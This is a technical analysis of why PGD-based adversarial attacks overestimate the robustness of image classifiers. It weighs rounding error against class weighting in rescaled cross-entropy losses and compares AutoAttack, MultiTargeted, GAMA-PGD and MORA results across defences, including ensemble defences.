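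Other differences between the 2023 and 2025 experiments had effects at least as large. The later experiments used a cosine schedule for the step size and fixed the random seed. Under T-MIFPE, robust accuracy was 53.27% for TRADES and 30.08% for an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 53.22% and 29.60% under the older loss with the linear schedule. Someone choosing between these attacks would have done better to keep the linear schedule than to adopt the new loss.

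Yu and colleagues claim gains over GAMA-PGD on every network, but their results include four exceptions, two on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet. They also acknowledge that they ran no experiments on targeted attacks, so half of the theory remains untested.

### A fixed bound on the error

The derivation of t* depends on how large the rounding error is. Yu and colleagues assume a worst case in which the error has a fixed size, 2^−23 in single precision, however large or small the gradient term is. The relative error is then at most

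2^−23 / |c(1 − p_1) · ∇(z_2 − z_1)|

This bound falls as the term grows, which is their reason for maximising c(1 − p_1).

Over most of their range, the spacing between floating-point numbers is roughly proportional to their size. The distance from 1 to the next single-precision number is 2^−23, but near 0.001 the spacing is about a thousand times smaller. Rounding to the nearest number therefore changes a result by at most about 0.000006% of its value, for any size between roughly 10^−38 and 10^38. For a gradient entry of 0.0001, a fixed error bound of 2^−23 would allow a relative error of 0.12%, about 20,000 times too much.

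Dividing a gradient by two changes the power of two in each entry but not its digits. Every later rounding is the same in relative terms, and PGD takes exactly the same step unless an entry underflows. But under the fixed bound, the relative error would have doubled. The bound may still hold as a worst case, but the t that minimises it need not minimise the actual error.

A fixed error is a better description of the subtraction 1 − p_1. When the classifier is confident, p_1 is close to 1, and its rounding error is roughly 2^−24 however small the difference is. But the attack multiplies the whole result by c, including the error, so c cancels out of the relative error:

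2^−24 / (1 − p_1)

This quantity keeps falling as t approaches zero, so it can't explain why the best value of t is near 1. It is also small on the networks where rounding is supposed to be the explanation. It is about 0.13% at a gap of 10, which is near the top of the range on TRADES, and about 0.00002% at a gap of 1.

The spacing is also fixed among the very smallest numbers in each format. In half precision, these are the numbers below about 0.00006, and gradient entries can easily be that small. This may be why the relative error and the share of zeros rose again at low T in Yu and Xu's half-precision experiments. In single precision, the threshold is about 10^−38, so the same effect is unlikely on a network with small logit gaps.

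## Whether rescaling removes rounding error or changes the direction of attack

Dividing a network's logits by the logit gap makes cross-entropy a better loss for PGD. On neural level sets, whose gaps run into the thousands, the division clearly helps by keeping the gradient from underflowing to zero. But rescaling also lowered the measured robust accuracy of two of the three networks whose gaps Yu and Xu plotted, even though those gaps are far too small to cause underflow. Yu and Xu argue that rescaling helps by reducing rounding error. Another possible explanation is that it changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which would change the direction of the attack even without rounding error. Yu and Xu don't discuss this possibility, which is inferred from the gradient formula, but several published results bear on it.

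### What scale does to the gradient

Multiplying every logit by c changes the cross-entropy gradient to

c · Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y), summed over every wrong class i

where the p_i are now the probabilities of the rescaled logits. With two classes, the sum has a single term, and both c and p_i are positive, so in exact arithmetic rescaling doesn't change PGD's step.

With three or more classes, the weights of two wrong classes i and j are in the ratio

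p_i / p_j = exp(c(z_i − z_j))

which depends on c. A large c gives nearly all the weight to the runner-up, as the margin loss does. As c approaches zero, the weights of the wrong classes become equal. Dividing by the gap can therefore move the weights either way. In these two cases, the correct class leads two wrong classes by the amounts shown, and the shares are fractions of the total wrong-class weight:

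| Leads of the correct class | Shares before | Divisor | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 8 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.62 and 0.38 |

An invented classifier with one input shows that the direction of an attack can decide whether it succeeds. The input x starts at 0, and the attacker can move it anywhere from −1 to +1. The correct class, A, leads class B by 5 − 4x and class C by 6 + 8x. At x = +1 the leads are 1 and 14, so the classifier still picks A. At x = −1 they are 9 and −2, so it picks C.

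At the start, the correct class leads B by 5 and C by 6, so B gets 0.73 of the weight and C gets 0.27. Raising x shrinks the lead over B at a rate of 4 and widens the lead over C at a rate of 8. The gradient has the sign of 0.73 × 4 − 0.27 × 8, which is positive, so PGD raises x to +1 and fails. Dividing the logits by 5 changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45. Now 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 8 is negative, so PGD lowers x to −1 and succeeds. Rounding doesn't cause this change, because at these gaps single precision computes the probabilities with an error of about 0.001%.

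Rescaling changes the weights most near the decision boundary. If the correct class leads two others by 0.01 and 0.5, ordinary cross-entropy gives the runner-up only 0.62 of the weight. Dividing by 0.01 turns the leads into 1 and 50, and the runner-up gets practically all of it. Yu and Xu attribute the stalling of TRADES attacks near the boundary under cross-entropy to rounding error. The attacks could also have stalled because they kept pushing toward classes that couldn't win, whereas a rescaled loss concentrates on the class closest to winning.

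In their later theory, Yu and colleagues write the same gradient as

c(1 − p_1)∇(z_2 − z_1) + c(1 − p_1 − p_2)∇(z_3 − z_2) + …

with the logits in descending order. They choose the scale that makes the first coefficient largest, so as to reduce its relative error. But the scale also changes the ratio of the second coefficient to the first, which is the share of the weight that goes to classes below the runner-up. In the first row of the table, that share rises from 0.27 to 0.47. A scale chosen for numerical reasons can't avoid changing the direction as well.

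### Half, single and double precision

If rounding error makes an attack fail, higher precision should make it succeed. Yu and Xu tested this on the TRADES network in half, single and double precision. At each precision, they ran both ordinary PGD with cross-entropy and 100-step attacks that hold the scaled gap at a fixed value T.

Only the underflow threshold changed across the three formats. Robust accuracy under ordinary PGD was "nearly unchanged", and the fixed-T attacks depended on T in much the same way.

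Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy, because it requires considerably more computation and only delays underflow without solving the rest of the problem. They still attribute the effect of T to relative error.

The theory predicts that the best T should be the same in every format, because Yu and colleagues' formula for the best scale before an untargeted attack succeeds contains the logits but no term for precision. Their bound on the rounding error, however, is 2^−10 in half precision, 2^−23 in single and 2^−52 in double, so moving from single to double makes the bound about 540 million times smaller. If rounding error explained why some values of T are worse than others, the curve should have flattened as the error shrank, but it kept a similar shape.

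The rival explanation predicts this result. The weights of the wrong classes depend on T and very little on numerical precision, so an attack with poor weights would do equally badly in any number format. In exact arithmetic, rescaling can change only these weights and the length of the gradient, and PGD does not use the length. Any effect of T that remains at high enough precision must therefore come from the weights.

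The experiment is strong evidence against rounding as the main cause on TRADES. However, it covers only one network, and Yu and Xu plotted the results without giving numbers for the small differences between formats.

### How many logits take part

Yu and Xu also tested whether an attack weakens when its loss leaves out some of the logits. To keep only the n largest, they scaled all the logits so that the next one fell 103.28 below the largest. At that gap, the weights of that class and every class below it underflow to zero in single precision. On TRADES, the attack grew stronger as n rose from 3 towards 10, although the whole plot covers little more than one percentage point.

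They think this is why the margin and DLR losses do worse than MIFPE. They also consider it an advantage that changing T in MIFPE adjusts how many logits take part. This is already half of the rival explanation, because which classes take part affects the direction of attack.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of logits. Suppose the correct class leads the nine wrong classes by 1, 2, 3, up to 9. Keeping three logits means multiplying the logits by 103.28/3, or about 34, which gives the third-ranked class about 10^−15 of the runner-up's weight. Keeping nine means multiplying by about 11.5, which still gives the third-ranked class only about 10^−5 of that weight. Unless some wrong classes are nearly tied, the runner-up almost entirely determines the direction of both attacks.

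Rounding also differs between the two settings. At a scaled gap of 34, it removes the part of the gradient that lowers the correct logit, but at 11.5 it does not. The improvement with n could therefore come from class weights, rounding or both.

In Yu and Xu's main results, using more logits also didn't always make an attack better. Excluding neural level sets, the margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on 15 of the 18 CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ test, although it uses two logits at a time and cross-entropy uses ten. On the other three, the margin loss was the weaker attack, by up to 0.97 points. Rounding in the softmax can't explain those three results, because the margin loss has no softmax.

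### Networks with small gaps

GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary, produces networks with very small gaps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked a GAIRAT network by multiplying its logits by ten before the softmax. The network's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.76% under 20-step PGD, and the scaled attack lowered it to 43.89%. Ten worked best of the factors they tried, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. For a network with standard adversarial training, the best factor was 1, and multiplying by ten gave a robust accuracy of 52.61%, compared with a published 46.73%.

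Hitaj and colleagues interpret the result on GAIRAT as restoring the gradient. Multiplying the logits makes the gradient longer, but PGD would have taken the same step with a shorter one. It also moves the correct class's probability closer to 1, which makes rounding slightly worse. The change in class weights explains the result better. If the correct class leads two other classes by 0.2 and 0.3, multiplying the logits by 10 raises those leads to 2 and 3, and the runner-up's share of the weight on the two classes rises from 0.52 to 0.73.

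*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) contains figures that help to check this. It reports the correct class's average lead on attacked training images, along with robust accuracy on test images. These are its results for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent:

| Training method | Average lead | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
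|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 3.66 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Max-margin training (MMA) | −0.56 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 37.2 |

On GAIRAT, the margin loss, which puts all the weight on the runner-up class, removed 22 of the 24 points by which the accuracy measured with cross-entropy exceeded AutoAttack's. On MAIL, another method that reweights training images, it removed 13 of 15. Under standard training, where the average lead is larger, the two losses gave similar results. Under max-margin training, the margin loss barely helped even though the average lead is below zero, so something else must have made PGD fail there.

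The same paper attributes the results for GAIRAT and MAIL to obfuscated gradients, partly because the query-based attack SPSA beat PGD on both, leaving GAIRAT with 47.4% accuracy. But an attack using the margin loss and ordinary gradients beat SPSA on every network in the table. GAIRAT's logits therefore evidently had usable gradients, which cross-entropy combined badly.

### Too little scale

The clearest sign that the scale of the logits can weaken an attack without rounding error comes from work on binary networks, whose weights can take only two values and whose gradients often vanish. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, scale the logits by a factor β chosen by one of two rules. One is based on how strongly the network amplifies changes to its input, and the other maximises the curvature of the loss. On a binary ResNet-18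 for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD was 26.98% without scaling and 0% with either rule.

They attribute the gain to gradient entries that scaling changed from zero to nonzero, and their measurements on this network are consistent with this. But the attacks also improved slightly on an ordinary full-precision ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one, both of which had almost no zero entries before or after scaling. On the adversarially trained network, accuracy under PGD fell from 48.73% to 47.17% with the first rule and to 48.54% with the second.

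Dividing that network's logits by ten had a much larger effect and weakened the attack, raising measured robust accuracy from 48.73% to 61.27%. Rounding error is very unlikely to be the cause, because the division moves the correct class's probability away from 1, to where single precision can subtract it from 1 accurately. The division certainly evens out the wrong classes' weights in the gradient.

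A second test gave a consistent result. Gupta and Ajanthan varied a setting that, by their formula, limits the spread between the largest and smallest rescaled logits. Robust accuracy was 47.66% with a limit of about 23, 53.09% with a limit of 4.4, and 57.57% with a limit of 2.2, where no wrong class can have more than nine times the weight of another. They relate the best setting to the curvature of the loss and don't mention class weights. But they note that β affects the gradient's probability term nonlinearly, which is the mathematical basis of the rival explanation.

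*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) had earlier reported that, for one handwritten digit, raising the softmax temperature from 0.6 to 0.7 reversed the direction in which a perturbation fooled a binary network. Full-precision networks showed no similar effect, so we can infer little from this result about those in Yu and Xu's study.

### Attacks that change direction by other means

If a poor direction causes much of the overestimation, attacks that change the direction without rescaling should also reduce it. Several such attacks exist, including Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition.

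*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduces MultiTargeted, an attack that picks a new target class t at every restart and maximises z_t − z_y. In the invented example with classes A, B and C, the run aimed at B fails with a margin of +1, and the run aimed at C succeeds with a margin of −1.

Gowal and colleagues prove that this works for any classifier with linear logits and a convex set of allowed images, provided there is at least one restart for each wrong class. Each difference z_t − z_y is then linear, so climbing it leads to its maximum from any starting point. The margin loss is the largest of these differences, so it can have a separate peak for each wrong class, and PGD may climb a lower one.

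In a test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input, PGD with two random starts found an adversarial example 96.16% of the time when one existed. When only one wrong class was within reach, its success rate fell to 92.39%. MultiTargeted always succeeds in these cases. PGD's failures come from the shape of the loss, so they would occur even in exact arithmetic.

There is no such guarantee for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues show that ordinary PGD can do better in constructed cases. MultiTargeted reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 53.07%, slightly below the 53.22% that MIFPE reached, although MIFPE used a single run of 100 steps. On Mądry and colleagues' networks, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.03% for CIFAR-10 and 88.36% for MNIST. Ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21%, so using separate targets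 isn't always more effective than good tuning.

Output Diversified Initialization (ODI), by Tashiro and colleagues, spreads out the starting points of the search by pushing the logits in random directions. Random starting points in the box of allowed images can produce nearly identical logits, so many restarts may repeat the same search. In Ma and colleagues' tests, ODI beat PGD by 22 points on the adversarial interpolation network, but it also used the margin loss, so the different starting points may not account for the whole gain.

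Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, switch between losses during a single run. With 100 steps and no restarts, the alternating attack beat the corresponding single-loss attacks on all 25 networks they tried (15 on CIFAR-10, six on CIFAR-100 and four on ImageNet). It also worked better than two other ways of combining losses. They list vanishing cross-entropy gradients among the reasons not to rely on one loss, but attribute the gain to a wider search, because the alternating attack passed through points that were further apart.

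GAMA-PGD allows the closest comparison with rescaling. As Antoniou and colleagues describe it, Sriramanan and colleagues add a term to the margin loss that rewards moving the network's outputs away from those for the original image. The term's weight falls to zero during the run, so it changes the attack's early direction but not its final objective. GAMA-PGD doesn't rescale the logits, and its failure on neural level sets suggests that it isn't protected against numerical errors in the softmax.

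On the other 18 CIFAR-10 networks in Yu and Xu's ℓ∞ test, the attack without the numerical remedy still lowered robust accuracy by an average of 2.66 points compared with cross-entropy, about 94% of MIFPE's 2.83-point reduction. On the hypersphere embedding network, which has very small gaps, the reductions were 7.06 and 7.58 points, respectively.

GAMA-PGD has its own schedule of step sizes, so its loss may not account for all of its improvement. It also did slightly worse than cross-entropy on all seven MNIST networks, and 4.6 to 8.5 points worse on all seven networks in the ℓ2 test. Its good results on these 18 networks show that most of MIFPE's gain there is available without reducing rounding error, but they don't prove that MIFPE also works by changing the direction of attack.

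### An experiment that would decide

The two explanations make different predictions once an attack sets its class weights separately from the scale of its logits. An evaluator could compute a weight w_i for each wrong class at every step, hold the weights constant, and move along the sign of

Σ w_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

One attack would use weights computed from the original logits, and the other would use weights computed from the rescaled logits. Both would run in double precision or higher, from the same starting points and with the same step sizes. If the attack using the rescaled logits still gave a lower robust accuracy, the difference would have to come from the direction of attack.

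The converse test would keep the weights fixed and multiply the loss by different constants, in both single and double precision. Exact arithmetic would give the same gradient signs for every constant, so any difference in robust accuracy would measure the effect of numerical error. Counting the pixels whose gradient signs change at each step would show how often rounding alters the attack.

A two-class network would be a simpler test, because rescaling can't change the direction of attack there in exact arithmetic. Yu and Xu used two classes to calculate the relative error, but they attacked networks with ten or more. If MIFPE still beat cross-entropy on a two-class network with small gaps, rounding would be the only remaining explanation.

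## One cause or several: how different attacks fail on the same defences

Settling whether rounding or direction explains why rescaling helps would not show whether a single fault causes most overestimation. Yu and colleagues write as if one does when they complain that ensemble attacks such as AutoAttack and latent-feature attacks such as LAFEAT "lack a fundamental analysis of the root causes", and when they credit the work on the MIFPE loss with finding a fundamental reason. But elsewhere in the same paper they claim only that arithmetic errors contribute to the problem, and Yu and Xu had already conceded that the relative error is not the only factor.

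The complaint is unfair to Croce and Hein, who named PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss and the lack of variety among attacks as causes of overestimated robustness. They also explained how underflow can stop PGD, three years before MIFPE.

The complaint is fairer about variety, because relying on one kind of attack explains why evaluators didn't notice that PGD had failed, but not why it failed. An ensemble of attacks can correct an error without revealing its cause.

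### What it takes to show a cause

Overestimation depends on both the attack and the network, so a proposed cause has to explain why a particular attack fails on a particular network. Three kinds of evidence would show that it does. Removing the proposed cause should close the gap between the attack's result and the best known result. Adding it to a network without such a gap should create one. Measuring it before running the attack should predict which networks will have a gap.

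Yu and colleagues test for a cause mainly by removing it. Their rescaled losses beat cross-entropy on every network they tested, and they conclude that cross-entropy suffers from arithmetic errors. But rescaling also changes the weights of the wrong classes, so the improvement doesn't show which change helped. A remedy that helps on every network can also leave most of the overestimate in place. On an MNIST network with fast adversarial training, they report 86.82% robust accuracy under cross-entropy, 86.59% under their best loss and 82.93% under AutoAttack, so rescaling closed 0.23 points of the 3.89-point gap between cross-entropy and AutoAttack.

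Underflow passes all three tests, though on few networks. Dividing the logits removes it, as it did for the neural level sets network, and multiplying them adds it just as easily. If a network without underflow has a logit gap of 5, multiplying its logits by 100 raises the gap to 500, far above the single-precision threshold of about 103. The network's decisions and vulnerability stay the same, but its cross-entropy gradient underflows to zero. The size of the gap predicts where underflow will happen.

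The evidence for imbalanced gradients is less complete. Ma and colleagues call a network susceptible when PGD and their own attack give substantially different robust accuracies. This definition identifies the cause by its effect, so it can't be used to predict anything. They measure the gradient imbalance ratio separately, but concede that it doesn't predict the size of the error.

### Six networks under the same attacks

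If overestimation had one cause, the same attacks should do badly wherever it occurs. Croce and Hein ran the same attacks on every network without random components, which makes their results a good place to check. These are robust accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR, untargeted | DLR, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
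| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 64.42 | 48.96 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | – | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 31.27 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Standard adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57 | 89.75 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

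(The untargeted DLR attack isn't part of AutoAttack. It had five random starts, the cross-entropy attack had one run, and the targeted attacks had nine targets each.)

Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 serves as a control. Its published robust accuracy of 47.04% was three points too high. Auto-PGD with ordinary cross-entropy removes 2.29 of those points, and changing the loss and adding three more attacks removes only the other 0.71. The overestimate was therefore probably due mainly to a weak search. Any theory that cross-entropy is generally at fault has to explain why it does so little harm on this network.

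For feature scattering, by contrast, the gains came from changing the loss. Auto-PGD improved the search but kept the old cross-entropy loss, and it did no better than the original evaluation, which had reported 60.6% robust accuracy. Switching to the untargeted DLR loss lowered accuracy by more than 15 points, and the targeted version lowered it by nearly 12 more, for a total of 27.

Underflow probably does not explain why gradient-based attacks fail on feature scattering, because this defence uses label smoothing, which limits the logit gap. If the target probabilities are 0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 shared equally among nine wrong ones, a network that matches them exactly has a gap of log(0.9/0.0111), or about 4.4. Even with a correct-class target of 0.9999, the gap would be only about 11.

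Imbalanced gradients and poor class weights explain the failure equally well, because with cross-entropy they can be two descriptions of the same sum. Ma and colleagues found that on feature scattering and three other defences, PGD with cross-entropy did about as well as PGD that only lowered the correct-class logit, as one would expect if the wrong-class gradients cancelled out. Label smoothing gives the wrong classes similar logits, so each gets about a ninth of the wrong-class weight. Suppose that raising a pixel raises one wrong logit at a rate of 0.9, lowers each of the other eight at a rate of 0.1, and raises the correct logit at a rate of 0.2. The wrong logits then rise at an average rate of (0.9 − 0.8)/9, or about 0.01. This is less than the correct logit's 0.2, so the attack lowers the pixel, although raising it would bring the first wrong class closer to winning. This error can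 be described as the correct-class term dominating or as the weights being spread over too many classes.

The margin loss involves only one wrong class at a time, so it can separate the two explanations. On these four defences, raising the wrong-class logit alone had worked better than the margin loss, which favours imbalance. The DLR formula suggests how AutoAttack copes with the same problem, although Croce and Hein don't discuss this. Let n be the correct class's lead over the target and D the denominator of the targeted DLR. While the classifier is right and the target isn't the third- or fourth-ranked class, the gradient gives these weights to the two logits:

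- target logit: 1/D
- correct-class logit: −(D − n)/D²

If the correct class has a logit of 5, the target 0.2 and the next two classes 0.1 each, then n is 4.8 and D is 4.9. The target gets a weight of 0.204 and the correct class only −0.004, so the correct-class logit has almost no influence on the attack, much as when Margin Decomposition follows the wrong-class term alone. With more widely spread logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.222 and −0.123. The targeted DLR therefore nearly removes the dominant correct-class term when the wrong classes are almost tied, which is when label smoothing makes that term a problem.

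However, targeting nine classes in turn also corrects a poor choice of class, so the results on feature scattering don't show how much of the attack's success comes from that correction. Testing a targeted margin loss with Auto-PGD's step sizes would help separate the effects, because that loss keeps both terms at full weight. Ma and colleagues' closest comparison, on adversarial interpolation, used much smaller steps for the margin loss.

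The cross-entropy attack also appears to fail on Pang and colleagues' 2020 network, which was trained with a replacement for softmax cross-entropy, but the pattern of results is different. Untargeted DLR alone reduces accuracy to less than half a per cent, so the attack needed a different loss but no list of targets. Either underflow or poor class weights could explain this. Counting the zero entries in the gradient, as Croce and Hein report doing for neural level sets, would help to distinguish between them.

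On the network with Jacobian regularisation, the cross-entropy attack nearly succeeds by itself, but FAB fails. FAB follows the gradients of the logits and uses no loss, so a fault in cross-entropy can't explain its failure. The class boundaries may curve too sharply for FAB's flat approximation, but we can't confirm this from the accuracies alone.

### Discontinuous activations

The k-Winners-Take-All network, by Xiao and colleagues, is the clearest case of a fault that no change of loss can fix. The network's accuracy under FAB was 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, so FAB found no adversarial examples. FAB's linear approximation fails because the logits jump between the image and the estimated boundary.

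Auto-PGD found many adversarial examples, apparently with some help from chance. Of the 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, this network is the only one where untargeted DLR with five random starts beat the targeted version with nine targets. New starting points helped more than new targets, as one would expect if the gradient describes only a tiny region around the image. Square Attack compares the outputs at two separate points, so it can benefit from a jump in the output that doesn't show up in any gradient.

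Neither underflow nor imbalance explains this pattern. The DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, yet both DLR attacks left robust accuracy more than 10 points higher than Square Attack did. FAB found no adversarial examples, even though it doesn't combine the two terms of a loss.

Discontinuity also does well on the three tests. Averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood, as Tramèr and colleagues did, closes the gap. Adding the activation creates a gap of about 13 points without adversarial training and about 50 with it. We can predict from the activation's design that gradients will be misleading, but not by how much.

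### The same defences on MNIST

Square Attack's strength on MNIST might seem to come from the defences tested there, but six of those nine methods also appear in the CIFAR-10 results. This makes it possible to hold the method constant and change the data. The figures are again robust accuracies in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, targeted DLR | CIFAR-10, Square | MNIST, targeted DLR | MNIST, Square |
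|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.28 | 53.10 | 90.57 | 88.56 |
| TRADES | 53.10 | 59.43 | 93.58 | 92.97 |
| Fast adversarial training | 43.22 | 53.32 | 86.34 | 83.07 |
| Max-margin training | 41.74 | 55.53 | 94.62 | 91.42 |
| Training on learned, diverse attacks | 34.96 | 44.33 | 93.56 | 88.00 |
| Neural level sets | 41.16 | 47.99 | 94.16 | 90.86 |

For every training method, Square Attack is 6 to 14 points weaker than targeted DLR on CIFAR-10 but 0.6 to 5.6 points stronger on MNIST. So the training method can't be the whole cause. Something that changes with the dataset must also matter, such as the images, the architecture, or the perturbation limit, which is 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

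The loss does not explain the overestimated robustness of most of these MNIST networks, since attacks with cross-entropy and targeted DLR give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other for five of the six methods. The exception is neural level sets, where the cross-entropy attack leaves 99.10% robust accuracy, so the loss is one of two faults in that network.

Square Attack's success suggests gradient masking, but it can also result from a weak search by the gradient-based attacks. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the carefully tuned PGD attack that Gowal and colleagues describe reduced accuracy to 88.21%, slightly below the 88.50% left by all of AutoAttack. That network's gradients evidently do lead to adversarial examples, but AutoAttack doesn't follow them well enough at its standard settings. The other MNIST networks would need a similar test before we could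 assume the same of them.

In other respects the MNIST results resemble a milder version of those on k-Winners-Take-All. FAB was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on seven of the nine networks, and untargeted DLR with random starts beat the targeted version on six. The outputs of ordinary networks don't jump, but their ReLUs switch on and off, and a perturbation limit ten times as large gives them far more room to do so. The gradient at one image may therefore be a poor guide to how the network behaves across most of the allowed perturbations. If that is the reason, averaging gradients over a neighbourhood should help on MNIST too.

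### How an ensemble defence combines its members

An ensemble defence classifies each image with several networks and combines their outputs. Designers often train the networks to differ, hoping that a perturbation that fools one won't fool the rest. The defence can average the networks' logits, average their probabilities or take a majority vote, and each rule gives an attacker a different gradient.

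With averaged probabilities, the gradient of the ensemble's cross-entropy is

∇CE = w_1∇CE_1 + … + w_M∇CE_M, where w_m = p_m / (p_1 + … + p_M)

Here CE_m is the loss of member m, and p_m is the probability it gives to the correct class. Each ∇CE_m already contains a factor of 1 − p_m, so a member's influence is proportional to p_m(1 − p_m). For three members with probabilities of 0.999, 0.6 and 0.1, these products are 0.001, 0.24 and 0.09. The very confident member has almost no effect on the direction, even if it would be easy to fool.

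A majority vote has no useful gradient, because a small step usually doesn't change any member's vote. The attacker needs a substitute objective, and the obvious one is the sum of the members' margins, where a margin is the correct class's lead. Attacking this sum can fail even when every member is simple. In an invented example, the input x starts at 0 and can move between −1 and +1. Two members have a margin of 0.5 − x, and the third has a margin of 3 + 4x. The sum is 4 + 2x, so an attack that minimises it moves x to −1. The margins are then 1.5, 1.5 and −1, and the ensemble still votes for the correct class by two to one. An attack that ignores the third member succeeds by moving x to +1, where the margins are −0.5, −0.5 and 7 and two of the three members vote for the wrong class.

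If the ensemble averaged logits instead, the sum would be the right objective. No allowed x would fool this ensemble, since the total lead is never below 2. Disagreement among members about the direction is therefore not enough to cause overestimation. The attack must also combine their gradients in a way that conflicts with how the ensemble combines their answers, or the members must be nonlinear enough that the attack gets stuck after following the first direction.

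### MORA

Yu and colleagues support their criticism of existing attacks with MORA, a "model-reweighing" attack published in 2022 that changes how much each ensemble member's gradient contributes to a step. They tested it on ensembles that average probabilities, average logits or vote. They report that it beat recent white-box attacks on every ensemble examined and converged orders of magnitude faster. Most of the ensemble defences had robust accuracy at or near 0% for ℓ∞ perturbations within 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Those limits are well below the usual 8/255, or about 0.031, at which standard adversarial training still has a robust accuracy of 44%.

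Yu and colleagues take this work to show that ensemble attacks such as AutoAttack still overestimate the robustness of ensemble defences by a significant amount. They give three defences as examples, but Croce and Hein had already tested one of them, a method by Pang and colleagues from 2019 that promotes diversity among the members. At ε = 0.02, the results were:

| Version | Published | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | Square | AutoAttack |
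|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy 91.22% | 34.0% | 5.02% | 1.74% | 29.52% | 1.02% |
| Clean accuracy 93.44% | 30.4% | 0.18% | 0.01% | 88.55% | 0.00% |

One of the two versions also used adversarial training. The published robustness figures were more than 30 points too high, but AutoAttack can have overestimated robustness by at most 1.02 points for one network and zero for the other. Auto-PGD with plain cross-entropy had already removed most of the error, without treating the ensemble's members separately. AutoAttack may overestimate robustness more at smaller perturbation limits, or on other defences and voting rules, but using an ensemble isn't enough by itself to defeat it.

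MORA's success is evidence from removal that reweighting helps, but it doesn't clearly reveal a new cause. When gradients from different ensemble members cancel, the problem has the same form as imbalanced gradients, with networks in place of loss terms. Voting hides the gradient in the same way as thermometer encoding, because the output stays constant until it jumps. A member whose probabilities saturate can suffer from underflow like any single network. In an ensemble, these faults can occur together. To test whether combining networks is itself a cause, one could combine members whose robustness ordinary attacks measure accurately, without further training, and check whether the same attacks overestimate the robustness of the ensemble.

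*Strength in Numbers* (2018) comes close to that experiment. It attacked an ensemble of four adversarially trained networks and each member separately. The ensemble had a robust accuracy of 49.7%, while its members ranged from 23.7% to 43.9%. Conflicting gradients could explain the ensemble's higher score, but so could real robustness. The ensemble also classified 87.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 79.1% for its most robust member. Of the images it classified correctly when clean, the ensemble still classified 57% correctly under attack, compared with 55% for that member, so most of the increase in robust accuracy goes along with better accuracy on clean images.

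The same study removed the softmax from the ensemble, and robust accuracy fell to 48.7%. Clean accuracy also fell, to 86.4%, so the change had altered the ensemble's decisions as well as its gradient. The drop in robust accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the original attack failed because of its cross-entropy gradient.

A later defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", combines the hidden representations of a single model at several noisy image resolutions. Attacks on it produced noise that looked like the target class, which suggested that its gradients were meaningful. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) traces the defence's high scores to severe gradient masking, caused by randomness and by the way it combines the representations. Gradients that make sense to a person can evidently still guide an attack poorly. Standard adaptive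 techniques cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, at ε = 8/255.

The first version of that evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, contained a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version. A successful attack bounds robust accuracy only if its images stay within the threat model, so an evaluator has to check the size of each perturbation as well as whether the model misclassifies the image. The corrected results fit the known effects of randomness and masking, and can be explained without a separate cause specific to ensembles.

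### Separating the causes by experiment

The number of causes that seem to matter depends partly on which defences one examines. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compared a single strong attack, PMA, with a sequence of 17 attacks on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, and the results differed by less than one percentage point. Adding one attack to PMA lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.52 points, and the best addition was a targeted version of Auto-PGD. Different attacks mostly agree on these networks, so there is little error left for rival explanations to account for, unless all 17 attacks miss the same examples. The large, contrasting failures come mostly from defences published between 2018 and 2020.

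Those older defences are hard to use as evidence about causes because each changed several things at once. Feature scattering, for example, combines label smoothing with an unusual way of making training examples. Label smoothing also limits the scale of the logits, so comparing two published networks can't separate the effects of smoothing and scale.

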